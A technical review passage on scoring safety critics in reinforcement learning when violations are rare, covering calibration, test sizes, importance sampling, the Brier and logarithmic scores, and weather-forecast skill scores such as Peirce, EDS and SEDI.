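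ECE also gives little weight to rare cases, however dangerous they are. Suppose a critic outputs 0.05 for 1 action in 1,000 and the real risk of those actions is 0.5. With a base rate of 0.001, these actions cause half of all violations but add only 0.00045 to the ECE. The largest gap, rather than the average, would reveal the error, but Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this measure can depend entirely on a bin with a single case. They advise using ECE together with scores such as the Brier score, whose reliability term also measures these gaps. For rare events, reporting the ratio of observed to predicted violations in each group also helps. In this example, the ratio is 10.

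### What researchers have plotted so far

No one appears to have published a reliability diagram of a cost critic from constrained reinforcement learning. The closest is a diagram in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) for a network that uses images from a simulated racing car to predict whether the car will be on the track 100 frames later. Before correction, the network was overconfident when it put the car's chance of being safe above 50%.

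This network differs from a safety critic in two ways that matter for calibration. It learns directly from what happened in recorded runs, while most critics learn from their own later estimates. It also has no influence on the driving, so its forecasts cannot change the outcomes. Mao and colleagues used simulated tasks partly because they needed many violations, which real-world data rarely contain, so their results provide little evidence about forecasts near 0.001. ECE values from different tasks are also hard to compare. For example, a critic that always outputs zero on a task with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 has a lower ECE than most of their networks had even after correction.

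A few other papers run similar checks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) evaluates predicted risks with the Brier score and with ECE, using bins with equal numbers of cases. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares measured criticality with an estimate that takes little compute. For each level of the estimate, it plots the mean, median and 95th percentile of the measured values. The 95th percentile would be useful for safety critics too, because it shows how high the actual risk can be in states where the predicted risk is low. Measuring it for a safety critic would take many rollouts from each state, since one rollout gives only a 0 or a 1.

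### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a tester runs n independent episodes and sees k violations. The estimated rate is k/n, and its standard error as a fraction of the real rate p is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √k

For rare events, the precision of the estimated violation rate depends almost entirely on the number of violations observed. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 violations, which takes about 100,000 episodes at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Even then, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate.

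A test without any violations still gives an upper limit on the violation rate. If p is the chance of a violation in each episode, the chance of n safe episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to about 5% when np = 3. After n episodes without a violation, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Real rate | Episodes for a 30% standard error | Episodes for a 10% standard error | Clean episodes to rule out a higher rate |
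|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |

Evaluations in safe reinforcement learning are often much smaller than this. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) is more careful than most because it reports exact upper limits on the probability that an episode goes over its cost budget. For most methods, it pools 100 test episodes from each of five training runs and uses 90% confidence. Even if none of these 500 episodes went over budget, the upper limit would be about 0.5%.

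These figures are for a single overall rate. A reliability diagram needs enough violations at each forecast level, and lower forecasts take many more rollouts to check. Checking a forecast of 0.05 to within 10% takes about 1,900 rollouts from states where the critic gives that forecast, while checking a forecast of 0.001 takes about 100,000. A modest test is therefore enough for a tester who only wants to know whether states at a filter's threshold of 0.05 lead to violations about 5% of the time, at least in a simulator that can start from chosen states.

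Such a test would not find the dangers that the critic misses, because those have low forecasts. But large errors are easier to detect than small ones. If a critic outputs 0.0001 where the real risk is 0.001, its forecast implies 0.5 violations in 5,000 rollouts, while the real number will be about five on average. If the forecast were right, the chance of five or more violations would be about 1 in 6,000.

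### Steps in the same episode

Counting every step of an episode as a separate case makes a calibration test look more precise than it is. If each episode has 300 steps, 1,000 episodes give 300,000 forecasts. But if an episode ends in a violation and the forecast covers the whole episode, all 300 steps are labelled unsafe because of that one event, so ten such episodes count as 3,000 violations. The formula gives a standard error of about 2% if the tester counts steps and about 32% if the tester counts episodes, and the larger figure is much closer to the truth.

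If N cases have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of a single case. For an episode of 300 steps with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is about 0.5, so the mean over the episode is about as precise as the mean of two independent cases.

CORP's bands assume that cases are independent, or at least that their order does not matter, so they are far too narrow if a tester includes every step of each episode. The simplest remedy is to use one random step from each episode. Another is to keep all the steps but estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, though neither remedy makes up for a shortage of violations.

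### Finding rare failures faster

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how much effort a tester can save by choosing which situations to test. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical version fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as the training would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

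A network that predicts falls could help the tester find dangerous starting positions, but it needs examples of falls to learn from. Uesato and colleagues took them from earlier versions of the same agent, which were weaker and fell more often. Their network takes a starting position and a description of the agent, such as how long it had trained and how much randomness its actions contained, and predicts the probability of a fall. It is close to an undiscounted safety critic, except that it makes predictions only from the start of an episode.

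The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related situations. In the ideal case, the failure probability is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. The predictor can then learn from weak agents which starts are difficult, and it doesn't matter if it misjudges how strong the final agent is. It can therefore be useful for finding failures without being calibrated, as long as it gets relative risks right.

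To search for a failure, the program draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest prediction and repeats this until the agent fails. For the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated racing car that had to avoid hitting walls, it took 5 episodes, 198 times fewer than random testing. A simpler method, restarting from positions where the humanoid had fallen during training, took a median of about 10,000 episodes. This method found no falls for one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle all of those positions.

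### Estimating the rate from chosen cases

A search that looks for failures finds far too many of them to estimate a rate directly. Importance sampling corrects for this. If situation x normally occurs with probability p(x) but the tester samples it with probability q(x), each case gets the weight w = p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ w_i c_i

where c_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average for any choice of q that can produce every kind of failure. The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies.

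The best sampling distribution q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure from x. The square root comes from minimising the variance, which depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all situations. Intuitively, a very dangerous starting situation is worth extra runs, but a few are enough to give the tester a good idea of its failure rate.

For example, suppose 1 start in 1,000 is difficult and fails a quarter of the time, while the others fail once in a million. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 4,000. With the square-root rule, a third of the test episodes begin from difficult starts, and each failure has a weight of 0.003 if it came from a difficult start and 1.5 if it came from an ordinary one. This makes the variance about 115 times smaller than with random sampling, so the tester needs that many times fewer episodes for the same precision.

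The gains in the experiments were smaller. Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. This took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These are reductions of 34 and about 14 times, compared with 3,100 and 198 times for finding a single failure. Estimating the rate is harder because it requires accounting for every weakness rather than finding just one.

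If the predictor gives a dangerous situation almost no chance of failure, the tester will rarely sample it. Most estimates of the failure rate will then be too low because they miss that situation, and the few that include it will be far too high because it gets a huge weight. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the chosen ones and using the random result if it contains several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

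### Reweighting a reliability diagram

A tester can draw a reliability diagram from importance-sampled data, but has to weight the samples first. In each bin, the average forecast becomes Σ w_i q_i / Σ w_i, where q_i is now the critic's forecast, and the share of violations becomes Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i. Isotonic regression can use the same weights when it merges groups.

The critic described earlier outputs 0.05 for both glass doors and reflections. Glass doors make up half of these cases in normal use. If they make up 90% of the cases the tester's predictor picks, the unweighted share of violations is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.082, and the critic appears to underestimate danger. Weights of 0.56 for glass doors and 5 for reflections bring the share back to 0.05.

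If the tester selects cases using only the critic's forecast, cases with the same forecast have the same weight, and each point on an unbinned diagram needs no correction. ECE still needs the weights, because it depends on how common each forecast is. But selecting this way does not help much with the low forecasts, which contain the dangers the critic missed. Finding them efficiently requires a predictor that makes different mistakes from the critic, such as one trained on weaker agents.

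### Later work on rare failures

Later methods mostly try to prevent huge weights, often by mixing the chosen distribution with the normal one so that q(x) is at least εp(x) and no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when estimating the error rates of language models on tests they almost always pass. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture to give a high-confidence limit on the probability that a system fails from a given set of starting states.

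Mixing limits the damage from a poor predictor but does not make it find failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which also deals with language models, explains that an estimate can collapse even when sampling produces many more failures than before, if they are the wrong kinds. A high failure count therefore does not prove that a test covers the important dangers.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to a simulated four-legged robot. It fails about once in 2,800 runs, so observing 100 failures would take around 280,000 runs on random terrain. In about 120,000 runs on deliberately difficult terrain, the original controller failed more than 680 times, compared with about 43 expected on random terrain. After weighting, they estimated that their improved controller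 reduced the failure rate from 3.6 to 1.5 per 10,000 runs.

He and colleagues state that their predictor's output is a score for ranking risks, not a calibrated probability. This is partly because they train it on rebalanced data, in which safe moments are much scarcer than in reality. One weakness of their test is that the same predictor selects the training data, determines which controller acts and selects the test cases, so a danger that it fails to detect could go unnoticed at every stage.

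He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, in 50 trials with chosen starting positions. Because the weights were uneven, these trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, using (Σw)² / Σw². The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% range 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). They calculated these ranges by resampling whole episodes. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement when failures are this common. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, 50 trials with these weights would most likely contain no failures.

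## The Brier score when violations are rare

Since a calibrated critic can still be useless, a tester who compares critics needs a score that also rewards them for separating dangerous cases from safe ones. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (q_i − y_i)²

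Here q_i is the forecast for case i, and y_i is 1 if a violation follows and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if a violation follows and 0.09 if not. The examples again leave out discounting.

### Proper scoring rules

Dimitriadis and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the real probability of the event. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. If the real probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier penalty is

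p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Some natural alternatives fail this test, and badly for rare events. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome has an expected value of p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. Training or selecting critics by this measure would therefore favor a forecast of zero for every risk below 50%. The share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, with a cut-off of one half, is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each forecast falls. If 1% of cases end in a violation, every critic whose forecasts stay below 0.5 is 99% accurate.

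### Training on outcomes and training on estimates

If a critic is fitted by squared error to the observed outcomes of rollouts, its training loss is the Brier score on the training data. Most safety critics instead learn from their own estimates for later states, so their training loss can be tiny even when their Brier score is very poor.

Suppose runs last 300 steps, 1% of them end in a violation, and γ is 1. If a critic outputs 0.5 everywhere, each estimate equals the next one until the last step, where the training target is the run's outcome. Its average squared training error is 0.25/300, or about 0.0008. Its Brier score is 0.25, which is 25 times worse than the score for never predicting a violation. More training would eventually correct this critic, but a low training loss doesn't show that this has happened. The tester has to score the forecasts against complete rollouts.

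### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them again. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The tester first groups the cases by forecast. Group b contains a share w_b of all cases, its forecast is q_b, and a share y_b of its cases end in a violation. The average penalty within the group is

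y_b(1 − q_b)² + (1 − y_b)q_b² = (q_b − y_b)² + y_b(1 − y_b)

The term y_b(1 − y_b) is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The average variance within groups equals the total variance minus the variance between groups. With ȳ as the base rate, this gives

Brier score = Σ w_b(q_b − y_b)² − Σ w_b(y_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum, reliability, is the average squared gap between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal. Despite the name, a high value is bad. The second sum, resolution, measures how far the groups' violation rates are from the base rate, and a high value is good. Resolution depends only on how the forecasts sort the cases into groups, not on the forecasts' values. The last term, uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, so it depends on the task, not the critic.

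As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The Brier skill score expresses this as a fraction:

Skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

The split is exact only if all the cases in a group have the same forecast. A neural network rarely gives two cases the same forecast, so testers have to group similar forecasts into bins, and the terms then depend on the bins they choose. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid binning by scoring three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the fitted violation rates that replace them after isotonic regression, and the base rate for every case. The improvement from the first score to the second measures miscalibration, and the improvement from the third to the second measures discrimination. This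 works for any proper score.

### Four forecasters

Suppose a tester compares four forecasters on 10,000 independent cases, 100 of which end in a violation. One trivial forecaster always forecasts 0.01, and another always forecasts 0. Critic C forecasts 0.30 for 200 cases, 60 of which end in a violation, and 0.004 for the other 9,800, 40 of which do. Critic D ranks the cases the same way, but its forecasts are a tenth of C's, at 0.03 and 0.0004.

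| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.00990 | 0.00990 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.00010 | 0 | 0.00990 | 0.01000 | −0.010 |
| Critic C | 0.00000 | 0.00172 | 0.00990 | 0.00818 | 0.173 |
| Critic D | 0.00147 | 0.00172 | 0.00990 | 0.00965 | 0.025 |

C is almost perfectly calibrated, since 30% of its high-risk cases and 0.41% of the others end in a violation. Its skill is only 0.17, but no forecaster could do noticeably better if the real risk is the same for all cases within each group. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes the same point about medical forecasts, where even perfect probabilities can score close to the base rate's score if most patients have similar risks.

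D's forecasts for the 200 dangerous cases are ten times too low, and a filter with a threshold of 0.05 would let all of them through. D still has positive skill because its resolution is slightly larger than its reliability term, so a researcher could truthfully report that it "beats the base rate" without mentioning the low forecasts.

Rounded to two decimal places, all four forecasters score 0.01. The raw score varies so little for two reasons. First, Hoessly shows that an error of ε adds only ε² to the expected score, whatever the real probability. Forecasting 0 for a risk of 0.01 therefore adds the same 0.0001 as forecasting 0.51 for a risk of 0.50, although the first forecast rules out a real danger and the second error hardly matters. Second, dangerous cases are rare. D's error of 0.27 is large even after squaring, at 0.073, but it affects only 2% of cases, so it adds just 0.0015 to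 the average.

The problem grows as violations become rarer. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a critic that always predicts 0 gets a Brier score of 0.001, and one that always predicts the base rate gets 0.000999.

### Comparing scores between tests

A small difference in the Brier score can still be statistically clear. If the tester scores C and D on the same 10,000 cases, the gap between them is 0.0015 with a standard error of about 0.0004. If each critic gets its own 10,000 cases, the standard error rises to about 0.0012, because the number of violations varies by chance, and D would get the better score about one time in nine. However, the tester can compare two critics fairly on shared rollouts only if both are supposed to forecast the same policy, and each safety critic usually forecasts the behaviour of a different agent.

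Scores from tasks with different base rates are even harder to compare. In one of Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, while in another, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts scored 0.167. The skill score only partly corrects for the base rate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) argues that forecasters who faced different events with different frequencies cannot be compared fairly, and that a skill score can stop being proper if the same outcomes determine both the forecaster's score and the reference.

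Pooling tasks creates a related problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin flips gets about 0.10 overall, which is better. Likewise, if a tester averages a critic's score over a task with frequent minor contacts and a task with rare serious falls, the contacts will largely determine the result.

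### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the other common strictly proper score. Its penalty is −ln q if a violation occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Cross-entropy is the same quantity under another name. When the forecast is close to the real probability, the expected penalty for being wrong is roughly

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

This is the Brier penalty divided by 2p(1 − p). The divisor is 0.5 at a real risk of 0.5 and about 0.002 at a real risk of 0.001, so the penalty for the same absolute error is about 250 times as large at the lower risk.

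The difference is clearer when the errors are larger. The table gives both scores for the same 10,000 cases and adds two critics whose forecasts are a hundredth and a thousandth of C's.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Critic C | 0.0082 | 0.038 |
| Critic D (C divided by 10) | 0.0097 | 0.053 |
| C divided by 100 | 0.0100 | 0.075 |
| C divided by 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.098 |
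| Always 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Always 0 | 0.0100 | infinite |

Switching to the logarithmic score does not fix the problem with D, which still beats the base rate. Dividing C's forecasts by ten removes 86% of its advantage over the base rate on the Brier score and 84% on the logarithmic score. Lowering the forecasts further hardly changes the Brier score, because they are already near zero and the squared error for a missed violation cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic score keeps getting worse, and on that score the critic whose forecasts are a hundred times too low does clearly worse than the base rate.

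Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this is reason enough to stop using the Brier score. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above a forecast of 1 in 400, because 0 is closer in absolute terms. Jewson calls the forecast of 0 a failure and the other a reasonable attempt. He acknowledges that this is an appeal to intuition, and he limits the argument to people who don't yet know what decisions they will base on the forecast. Someone who does know, such as an engineer with a fixed filter threshold, can compare the quality of the resulting decisions instead.

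Benedetti (2010) makes a more formal argument for the logarithmic score in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*. He argues that a score should be additive, should be strictly proper, and should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, not on how the forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes. He proves that only the logarithmic score meets all three requirements, and shows that the Brier score approximates it for single events. But the Brier score fails the third requirement only when there are more than two possible outcomes, and a violation either happens or doesn't. For safety critics, the better argument for the logarithmic score is therefore the practical one that it measures errors relative to the size of the risk.

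The weakness of the logarithmic score is its infinite penalty for a violation after a forecast of exactly 0. One such case among 10,000 makes the critic's average infinite, however good its other forecasts are. Jewson considers this fair, since nobody can be completely certain. But it doesn't help a tester choose between two critics that both forecast 0 before a violation, perhaps only because of rounding.

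A common fix is to cap the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, describes an option that treats the probability of the observed outcome as at least 0.001, and shows that the score is then no longer proper. With this floor, a forecast of 0 receives a penalty of only 6.9 if a violation occurs and no penalty otherwise. When the true risk is below about 0.0027, which is the range that matters for rare violations, forecasting 0 has a better expected score than forecasting the true risk.

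A tester can avoid this by raising any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring it, whether or not a violation follows. Outputting 0 instead of the real risk then doesn't improve the critic's score, but the score can't distinguish between forecasts below 0.001.

Both scores treat violations and safe outcomes symmetrically, so a forecast of 0.1 before a violation receives the same penalty as a forecast of 0.9 before a safe outcome. *Who has the best probabilities?* notes that one can construct proper scores without this symmetry. Such scores might suit a robot for which a collision is much worse than an unnecessary stop.

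### What earthquake forecasters found

Seismologists face the same difficulty because large earthquakes are rare in any one place. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, calculated how often a score would identify the better of two forecasts. They used a hypothetical map of 10,000 cells, each with a 0.001 chance of an earthquake, and compared the correct forecast with one that gave a third of that probability. They counted a forecast as better only if the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

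There was no winner in 79% of tests with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score. The wrong forecast won in only about 1 test in 2,000 with either score. When 10 earthquakes are expected, the correct forecast needs more than 11 to win on the logarithmic score and more than 12 to win on the Brier score. This difference of one earthquake accounts for the logarithmic score's advantage. When the lower forecast was correct, both scores produced no winner in 85% of tests, so using a better score doesn't remove the need for more events.

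The choice of score matters more for large errors. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* also treats a real five-year forecast for Italy as the truth and multiplies all its probabilities by a constant. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast with probabilities 1,000 times too low better than one with probabilities 4 times too high, and the logarithmic score reverses the order. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

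Serafini and colleagues mainly criticized a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used in official comparisons. It scores forecasts as competing bets for a shared pot, and it is generally not proper. In the 10,000-cell example, they used it to compare each forecast with a reference forecast that was five times too high. The forecast that was a third of the true value won 33% of the time, while the correct forecast almost never won.

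### Information the critic loses

Murphy's formula cannot show how much better a critic could have done with the same inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, add a term for this. Let S be the critic's forecast, C the violation rate among all cases with that forecast, and Q the real risk given everything in the critic's input. Then

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

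The first term is reliability again. The second, which they call the grouping term, is the information lost when the critic gives the same forecast to cases with different risks. The third is the randomness that would remain even if the critic made perfect use of the input.

For example, the earlier critic outputs 0.05 for both glass doors (real risk 0.09) and equally common reflections (real risk 0.01). The reliability term is 0, the grouping term is 0.04² = 0.0016, and the remaining randomness is 0.0459, which add up to a Brier score of 0.0475. Adjusting the output can't remove the grouping term, because any adjustment changes both forecasts in the same way.

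The split also depends on what counts as input. If the camera images of a door and a reflection differ, a better network could tell them apart. If the images are identical, Q is 0.05 for both, the grouping term is 0, and the same 0.0016 becomes part of the remaining randomness, so the robot needs a better sensor. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a four-term version of the split that separates the two kinds of loss.

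Critic C could have the same flaw on a larger scale. Suppose 80 of its 9,800 low-risk cases have a real risk of 0.5 and the rest have none. The expected number of violations is still 40, and C still looks perfectly calibrated. But the grouping term is 0.0020, which is more than C's entire resolution. An evaluator who sees only one outcome per case cannot distinguish this mixture from a uniform risk of 0.004.

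In a simulator, a tester could find out whether the cases differ in risk by running each one twice from the same state and action. If all 9,800 cases had the same risk, the expected number with a violation in both runs would be about 0.16. With 80 hidden dangers, the expected number would be 20.

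## Separating dangerous actions from safe ones

Discrimination is a critic's ability to give higher forecasts to violations than to safe cases. It depends only on the order of the forecasts. Critics C and D from the previous section rank the cases the same way, so they discriminate equally well even though D's forecasts are ten times too low.

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a random violation case has a higher forecast than a random safe case, counting ties as half. The measure is 0.79 for both C and D. A critic that always outputs the base rate scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Squaring every forecast or dividing every forecast by ten leaves the measure unchanged but can ruin calibration.

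This measure also equals the area under the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, a tester varies the threshold at which the critic flags a case and plots the share of violations it catches against the share of safe cases it flags. A safety filter uses only one point on this curve. With a threshold of 0.05, critic C catches 60 of the 100 violations and flags 140 of the 9,900 safe cases.

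### Hits, misses and false alarms

With a fixed threshold, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Violation follows | No violation follows |
|---|---|---|
| Critic flags the action | a (hits) | b (false alarms) |
| Critic passes the action | c (misses) | d (correct passes) |

The hit rate is H = a/(a + c), and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate is F = b/(b + d). With n cases in total, the base rate is p = (a + c)/n.

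Accuracy, the share of cases in the two correct cells, is a poor score for rare events. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, retell the case that started forecast verification. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of tornado forecasts for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains.

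| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Readers soon pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts still had skill. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of cases, so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would have included about two hits, and he had 28. His accuracy doesn't reflect this because his 72 false alarms outnumber his 28 hits. For the same reason, accuracy can favor a safety critic that passes every action over one that has some skill.

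### The Peirce skill score

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce responded to Finley's figures the same year with a different score:

Peirce skill score = H − F

Finley's hit rate was 0.549 and his false-alarm rate 0.026, so he scores 0.52. Always forecasting a tornado scores 0, as does never forecasting one, and perfect forecasts score 1.

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the literature suitable for rare and severe events. They require a score to correct for lucky guesses, to condition on what happened rather than on what was forecast, and to penalise misses more than false alarms. They illustrate the last requirement with two sets of 511 forecasts, each with five hits, six errors and an accuracy of 98.8%. The Peirce score is 0.82 for the set with one miss and five false alarms, and 0.50 for the set with five misses and one false alarm.

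The penalties depend on how rare the event is, because each miss lowers the score by 1/(a + c) and each false alarm lowers it by 1/(b + d). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, one miss lowers the score as much as 999 false alarms. This extra weight on misses, which Ebert and Milne consider a merit, comes from rarity alone. It doesn't reflect how much harm a violation does, so a scratched table and a crushed hand get the same weight if they are equally rare.

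Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, note that a calibrated forecast gets its best Peirce score when the threshold equals the base rate, p. Flagging a case with risk q adds to the hit rate in proportion to q/p and to the false-alarm rate in proportion to (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the first is larger whenever q is above p. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a filter whose threshold is chosen by this score therefore blocks every action with a risk above 0.001. That may suit a surgical robot, but a delivery robot would keep stopping for very small risks.

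### Why scores degenerate as events get rarer

Forecasters also found that the Peirce score and similar scores make it hard to tell good forecasts from bad ones as weather events become more extreme. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, and each time adjusted the forecasts so that there were as many alarms as events. As events became rarer, accuracy rose towards 1 even for random forecasts, while the Peirce score of the Met Office's weather model fell towards 0, which is what random forecasts score at any threshold.

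Hit rates fall as events get rarer. If a forecaster issues as many alarms as there are events but places them at random, the expected hit rate equals the base rate, p. The Met Office model's hit rate fell much more slowly, roughly as p^0.21. The hit rate of forecasts that repeated the previous six hours' rain fell roughly as p^0.48.

The table shows the effect for a hypothetical forecaster that has a hit rate of exactly p^0.21 and issues as many alarms as there are events.

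| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Peirce | Extreme dependency | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.923 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.988 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.998 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.9998 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Stephenson and colleagues proposed the extreme dependency score (EDS) as a score that does not degenerate:

EDS = 2 log p / log(a/n) − 1 = (log p − log H) / (log p + log H)

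If the hit rate is p^δ, the score equals (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) at any base rate, so it measures how quickly the hit rate falls as events get rarer. The Met Office model scored about 0.65, and forecasts that repeated the previous rainfall scored about 0.35. Random forecasts score 0.

The EDS formula leaves out false alarms. A critic that flags every action has a hit rate of 1, so log H is 0 and EDS is 1, the best possible score. Stephenson and colleagues therefore advise reporting EDS together with the frequency bias, the number of alarms divided by the number of events.

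In *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011), Ferro and Stephenson went further and said that EDS should be calculated only after recalibrating the forecasts, which means moving the alarm threshold until there are as many alarms as events. This prevents a forecaster from improving the score by flagging everything. Without recalibration, the score for very rare events can also depend on how the number of alarms changes, and it may still degenerate. Recalibration in this sense only matches the totals, so events given a 5% probability won't necessarily happen 5% of the time.

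They also proposed a replacement, the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI):

SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)]

SEDI is 0 for random forecasts and approaches 1 only when both error rates approach zero. Finley's forecasts score 0.75. Flagging everything no longer gives a perfect score, but Ferro and Stephenson still recommend recalibrating before using SEDI. SEDI is undefined if any of the four cells is empty.

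### Base-rate independence

SEDI is also base-rate independent, which Ferro and Stephenson define as depending only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They argue that a forecaster has no control over how many events occur, so that number should not affect the score. In their example, the hit rate stays at 0.55 and the false-alarm rate at 0.05 while the base rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3. EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34, although the forecaster is no worse, while SEDI stays at 0.71. The Peirce score is also base-rate independent.

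This property lets a tester add extra violations to a safety critic's test set without distorting the score. A test set with equal numbers of failed and successful runs, like the one Shithil and Liu used for SEVI, can give fair hit and false-alarm rates even if failures are rare in normal use. The chosen failures and successes must each resemble those that normally occur.

A base-rate-independent score can still change when violations become rarer. As a policy improves, it probably stops causing the most predictable violations first. The remaining ones are harder to predict, so the critic's hit rate, Peirce score and SEDI fall, even if the critic itself hasn't changed.

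Baggio and Muzy show that the Peirce score need not degenerate either. In their mathematical model, a quantity such as wind speed is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normally distributed. If the forecaster knows the true probabilities and predicts the event whenever its probability exceeds the base rate, the Peirce score rises towards 1 as the event gets rarer, because extreme values mostly occur when the predictable part is high.

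This comes with a huge number of false alarms. If the predictable part and the noise vary equally, their formulas imply alarms in 10% of cases for an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, or 100 alarms per event. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the ratio of alarms to events stays bounded. Whether the Peirce score degenerates therefore depends on how many false alarms the user will tolerate.

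Baggio and Muzy compared networks trained on yes-or-no labels with networks trained to predict the whole distribution of the underlying quantity. Their main finding, in simulations and on real wind and rain data from south-eastern France, was that predicting the distribution helped more as events became rarer, because yes-or-no labels discard information about near misses. Most safety critics learn from yes-or-no costs. A critic that instead predicted the distribution of the distance to the nearest obstacle might separate rare collisions better, although the evidence so far comes from weather.

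### Error rates in FOCAL

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that report both of a critic's error rates. Its method, FOCAL, learns only from recorded runs. At each step it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that its hazard critic marks as unsafe, and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If all 16 are marked unsafe, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

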